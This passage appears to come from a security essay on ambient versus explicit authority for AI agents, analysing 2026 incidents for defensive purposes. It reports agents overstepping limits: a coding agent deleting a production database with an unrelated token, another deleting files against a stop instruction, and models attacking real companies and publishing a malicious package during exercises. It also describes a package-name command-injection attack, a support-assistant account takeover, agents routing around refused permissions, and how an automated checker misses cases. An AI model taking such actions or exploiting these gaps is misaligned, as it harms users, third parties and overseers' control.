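The first row depends on Alice learning about the mistake in time. If she has a one-in-ten chance of not noticing it before the trash empties, the average loss from an error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 480 = 52.5 minutes. The expected loss is then 5.25 minutes, so the agent should ask. This is a realistic concern. Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents, and those that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted two matches, 11 told the user about the doubt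 in at most half of the runs where they acted.

The rule also assumes that the answer removes the doubt. If Alice would still choose the wrong file 4% of the time, the question reduces the probability of an error by only 6 percentage points, and the agent should multiply the loss by that reduction. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly has the agent ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty and improve its actions.

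The agents that Ji and colleagues tested didn't behave as if they followed such a rule. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared system and be impossible to undo. Developers can set the loss for each tool in ordinary code, so that permanent deletion always requires more certainty. The probability is harder to estimate, because a model's confidence score doesn't necessarily match how often it is right.

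### How a wrong guess fails

With ambient authority, an agent that guesses the wrong resource can usually still act on it. If Alice has 40 reports and the agent's credential covers them all, `delete_file` works on any of them. If the agent has handles to only two, it can't delete the other 38. When it tries to delete one of those, no report is lost, and it can ask Alice which one she meant, which takes her a minute.

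In one case from Anthropic's account, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the jobs there and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else. If its credential had consisted only of handles to that user's jobs, the agent couldn't have cancelled anyone else's, but it could still have cancelled the wrong one of the user's own.

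Limited handles can also enforce a scope that the user never stated. An agent with handles to only the two rubbish files could have cleaned up the folder without being able to delete `.env.old`. But something has to choose those two files first. If the same model searches for them and the runtime opens whatever the model finds, the model still has to guess which files the user meant, but does so before it gets the handles.

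The handles also have to be the agent's only way to reach the files. Salerno and colleagues point out that coding agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses a permission request. An agent that fails to delete a file through a handle might therefore try a general command-line tool, if it has one.

### Selecting an item and approving an action

Alice can resolve the ambiguity herself. The runtime shows her the matching reports with their dates and folders, she picks one, and the agent receives a handle that lets it delete that file and nothing else. Her selection both identifies the report and grants the agent the right to delete it, much as an "Open" dialog could do for a word processor. This works only if the list includes the report she means and shows enough detail for her to tell it from the others.

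Most coding agents instead propose an action and ask the user to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from an earlier figure of 93%. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by people paying less attention.

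The wording of approval requests is also a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` can't tell from the command which files the script will change.

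Anthropic's automated check is another model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, often because it treated something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR", as consent for a more drastic action. The check doesn't see the agent's search results, which protects it from hostile text in them. But if the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the check can't tell whether the agent found the identifier in a search or made it up.

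Choosing a report from a list takes more effort than answering a yes-or-no request, because Alice has to at least look at the options. That might make her more careful, or she might get used to picking the first report. The approval studies tested only yes-or-no requests, so they don't show which is more likely.

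## Incidents and what they reveal

Researchers set the traps in the experiments above. Incident reports come from systems that people were using or testing for other reasons. Four questions help to establish whether the choice between ambient and explicit authority mattered in a given case:

1. Who named the resource that the program acted on?
2. Whose authority did the program use?
3. What did the system check before it acted?
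4. Would the harm still have happened if the program had held references only to what its task needed?

The table gives short answers for five cases from 2026. The last column is a matter of judgment, and most of the reasoning below is about that column.

| Case | Who named the target | Whose authority | What the system checked | Would explicit authority have stopped it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
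| Meta's support assistant | The attacker, in a chat | Meta's power to reset passwords | Not whether the email address belonged to the account | Only if Meta had first established who owned the account |
| Amazon's package installer | Whoever supplied the package name | The sandbox's cloud role | The characters in the name | It would have limited the damage |
| PocketOS's database | The model | The account owner's, through a token made for other work | That the token was valid | Probably |
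| Anthropic's security tests | The model | The test machine's network connection | Nothing about the address | Yes, if set up correctly |
| A malicious package from one of those tests | The model | An account that the model had registered | That the account could publish | Not at the package repository |

### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help Instagram users who had lost access to their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for abusing it began to spread on Telegram on May 31. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes the attack:

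1. The attacker opened a chat with the assistant and named somebody else's account.
2. The attacker asked it to attach a new email address, which the attacker controlled.
3. The attacker requested a password reset, and the link went to that address.

The link was enough to take over any account whose owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta notified 20,225 people. According to Hackread's *Instagram Recovery Tool Bug Exposed 20,225 Accounts to Password Reset Abuse*, Meta's notice to Maine's attorney general dated the incident to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, so the abuse may have continued for about six weeks before Meta noticed. Meta then disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links it had generated.

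*Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) quotes a letter in which Meta's lawyer wrote that the tool had "worked properly" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". That code should have checked that the email address matched the one on the account. If this is right, the language model was a fairly minor part of the problem, and a web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse. The attackers were the assistant's users, so they didn't need to hide instructions in a document.

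This is otherwise very close to Hardy's compiler. The attacker couldn't reset the password but Meta's system could, and the attacker named both the account and the address. Stack Overflow proposes checking that the person is logged in as the account's owner. But people who need account recovery usually can't log in, so this check would exclude most of the people the tool was meant to help.

Explicit authority has the same difficulty. If Meta had reset passwords only for people who presented a reference to the account, the attackers would have failed, but so would an owner who had lost everything except the account's name. Some part of the system would still have to check who owns the account before issuing a reference, and that check is the step that failed.

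Removing the email argument would have been simpler. If the reset tool always sent the link to the address on file, an attacker could not redirect it, much as with the refund tool in OpenAI's guide, which takes no arguments. Owners who had also lost their email account would still need another way to prove their identity.

### A package name that ran commands

Amazon's AgentCore, a service for building agents, includes a Code Interpreter that runs code in a sandbox. A helper function, `install_packages()`, adds Python packages to the sandbox. Customers can attach an execution role, an identity with permissions in their Amazon cloud account.

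Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, showed that a package name could be enough to obtain the role's credentials. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, explains the first version of the attack:

1. An application passes a crafted package name to the helper.
2. The helper checks the name for five characters that have special meanings in the shell, then inserts the name into an installation command.
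3. The five characters don't include the newline. A name followed by a newline and a second command therefore passes the check, and the shell runs both.
4. The second command fetches the role's temporary credentials.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that the name could come from a user, text the agent had read, or a file in a stranger's code repository.

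Amazon replaced the list of forbidden characters with a pattern for valid names, but Garcia got around that too, because the pattern allowed almost anything inside the square brackets that Python's installer uses for optional extras. In July, Amazon released a version that quotes each name so that the shell treats it as text. The Amazon Web Services bulletin *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass "untrusted or model-generated input" to the helper.

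The first failure was that text meant to name a package worked as a command. The text didn't have to contain a shell command, because according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), it could instead be an option telling the installer to download from a different server. A fixed list of approved packages, which AWS recommends there as a workaround, prevents both attacks. Quoting does less, because an attacker could still supply the correctly spelled name of a malicious package, whose code would then run in the same sandbox.

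The second failure was ambient authority. AWS's guidance for the AgentCore runtime warns that any code inside the virtual machine can get the execution role's credentials by requesting them from a local address. The code doesn't have to show that the task needs them. As with other standing credentials, the service can't determine why a request was made. BeyondTrust noted that an attacker's activity could look like the application's own in Amazon's logs.

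BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need one. The injected command would still run, but there would be no cloud credentials for the attacker to take. If the code needed one storage folder, software outside the sandbox could hold the credential and give the code access to only that folder. The attacker could still damage or copy the folder's contents.

### The PocketOS database

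PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the events in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match.
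2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.
3. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway the token and a volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume immediately.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Both accounts print the same command. They differ on other points, partly because Crane wrote before the data came back:

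| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every Railway token had full power | Yes, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | Railway deleted them with the volume | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |
| Did PocketOS lose its data? | Railway had no answer after 30 hours | Railway recovered it |

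Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. In the meantime, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails.

Each side seems partly right about the tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, so Crane was wrong that nothing narrower existed. But these limits only restrict where a token works. Abdelwahab mentions permissions by type of operation only for OAuth, which Railway offers for third-party applications. If PocketOS had made a project token to manage its production domains, that token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

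Like the npm worms, the agent used a token it had obtained through ambient access to a file. The token covered everything in the account. If the file had contained only a reference for managing domains, the agent couldn't have used it to delete a volume.

A reference to the staging volume would have been less certain to help. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared a volume ID. If they did, a reference to the staging volume would also have referred to the production data. But a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, and neither account settles the question.

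Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. This protects customers even if the agent holds the right token but picks the wrong volume.

### Open network access in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security exercises. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target. Its instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. They stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

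A network address is a name that any program can write down, and a machine with an open connection will try to contact whatever address a program supplies. The models therefore chose the targets, and the test machine's connection let them reach any target without checking whether it was part of the exercise. The outside systems had their own checks, but these were weak enough for the models to get past.

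One model recognized that its target was a real company. Anthropic found that the model assumed the company was in scope because it could reach the company from the exercise and the name matched the fictional target's. Being able to reach a system on the open internet is no evidence of permission. It would be fairly good evidence in a system that follows "no designation without authority", where a program can refer only to things it may use. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

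If the model had received a connection to the exercise's own machines and no general network access, it couldn't have contacted the companies. Anthropic believes that the intended isolation would also have prevented the incidents. People can misconfigure either arrangement, but if they forget to grant a connection, somebody will probably notice because the agent can't start, whereas a network they forget to close leaves everything reachable.

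Either arrangement also depends on the software that enforces it. Anthropic contrasts its incidents with one that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw.

Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and been reckless in pursuing the task. Limiting the models' network access would have removed the opportunity to do harm in these cases, but it wouldn't have corrected either tendency.

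### Misusing the right resource

In one of these incidents, the model registered its own account on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems downloaded and ran it.

PyPI correctly let the account publish its own package. A capability limited to publishing that package would have permitted the same act. Closing the network would have stopped it, but a developer's agent that publishes legitimate packages needs both the connection and the account, and its authority would be the same whether the package was useful or malicious. PyPI's security systems fixed the problem by removing the package after about an hour, not by restricting who could publish it. Similarly, in Rajani and colleagues' proof, the deputy writes to the correct location but the attacker controls the value.

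Crane also describes, second-hand, a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted a user's files and terminated running processes after the user had typed an instruction not to run anything. Someone on Cursor's team acknowledged a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

Coding agents normally need to change a project's files, so an agent given handles to only those files might still have been able to delete them. Withdrawing the handles when the user said to stop would have prevented any further deletions through them. But Cursor already had a mechanism for withholding the right to make changes, and it failed.

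### What incident reports leave out

Companies and researchers disclose incidents for particular reasons. Crane was angry with two suppliers and wanted other customers to know. Railway was defending its product, and BeyondTrust sells security software. Meta's figure comes from a notice to a state regulator. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organizations it had reached by its first report hadn't detected anything, so an incident may never become public if nobody looks for it.

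Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. These totals don't give a failure rate for ordinary agents, because all the incidents came from security exercises that ran without the usual safeguards.

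The other cases lack even a rough total. No one has published how many account recoveries Meta's assistant handled correctly, or how many agents work every day with access to an account-wide token and never use it. The reports therefore can't show how often ambient authority leads to harm, or whether agents with explicit authority have fewer incidents.

The answers to the fourth question also assume that nothing else would have changed. The PocketOS agent searched for a token when it needed one. If the first token it found had covered only domains, it might have kept searching, and the outcome would have depended on what else was on the disk.
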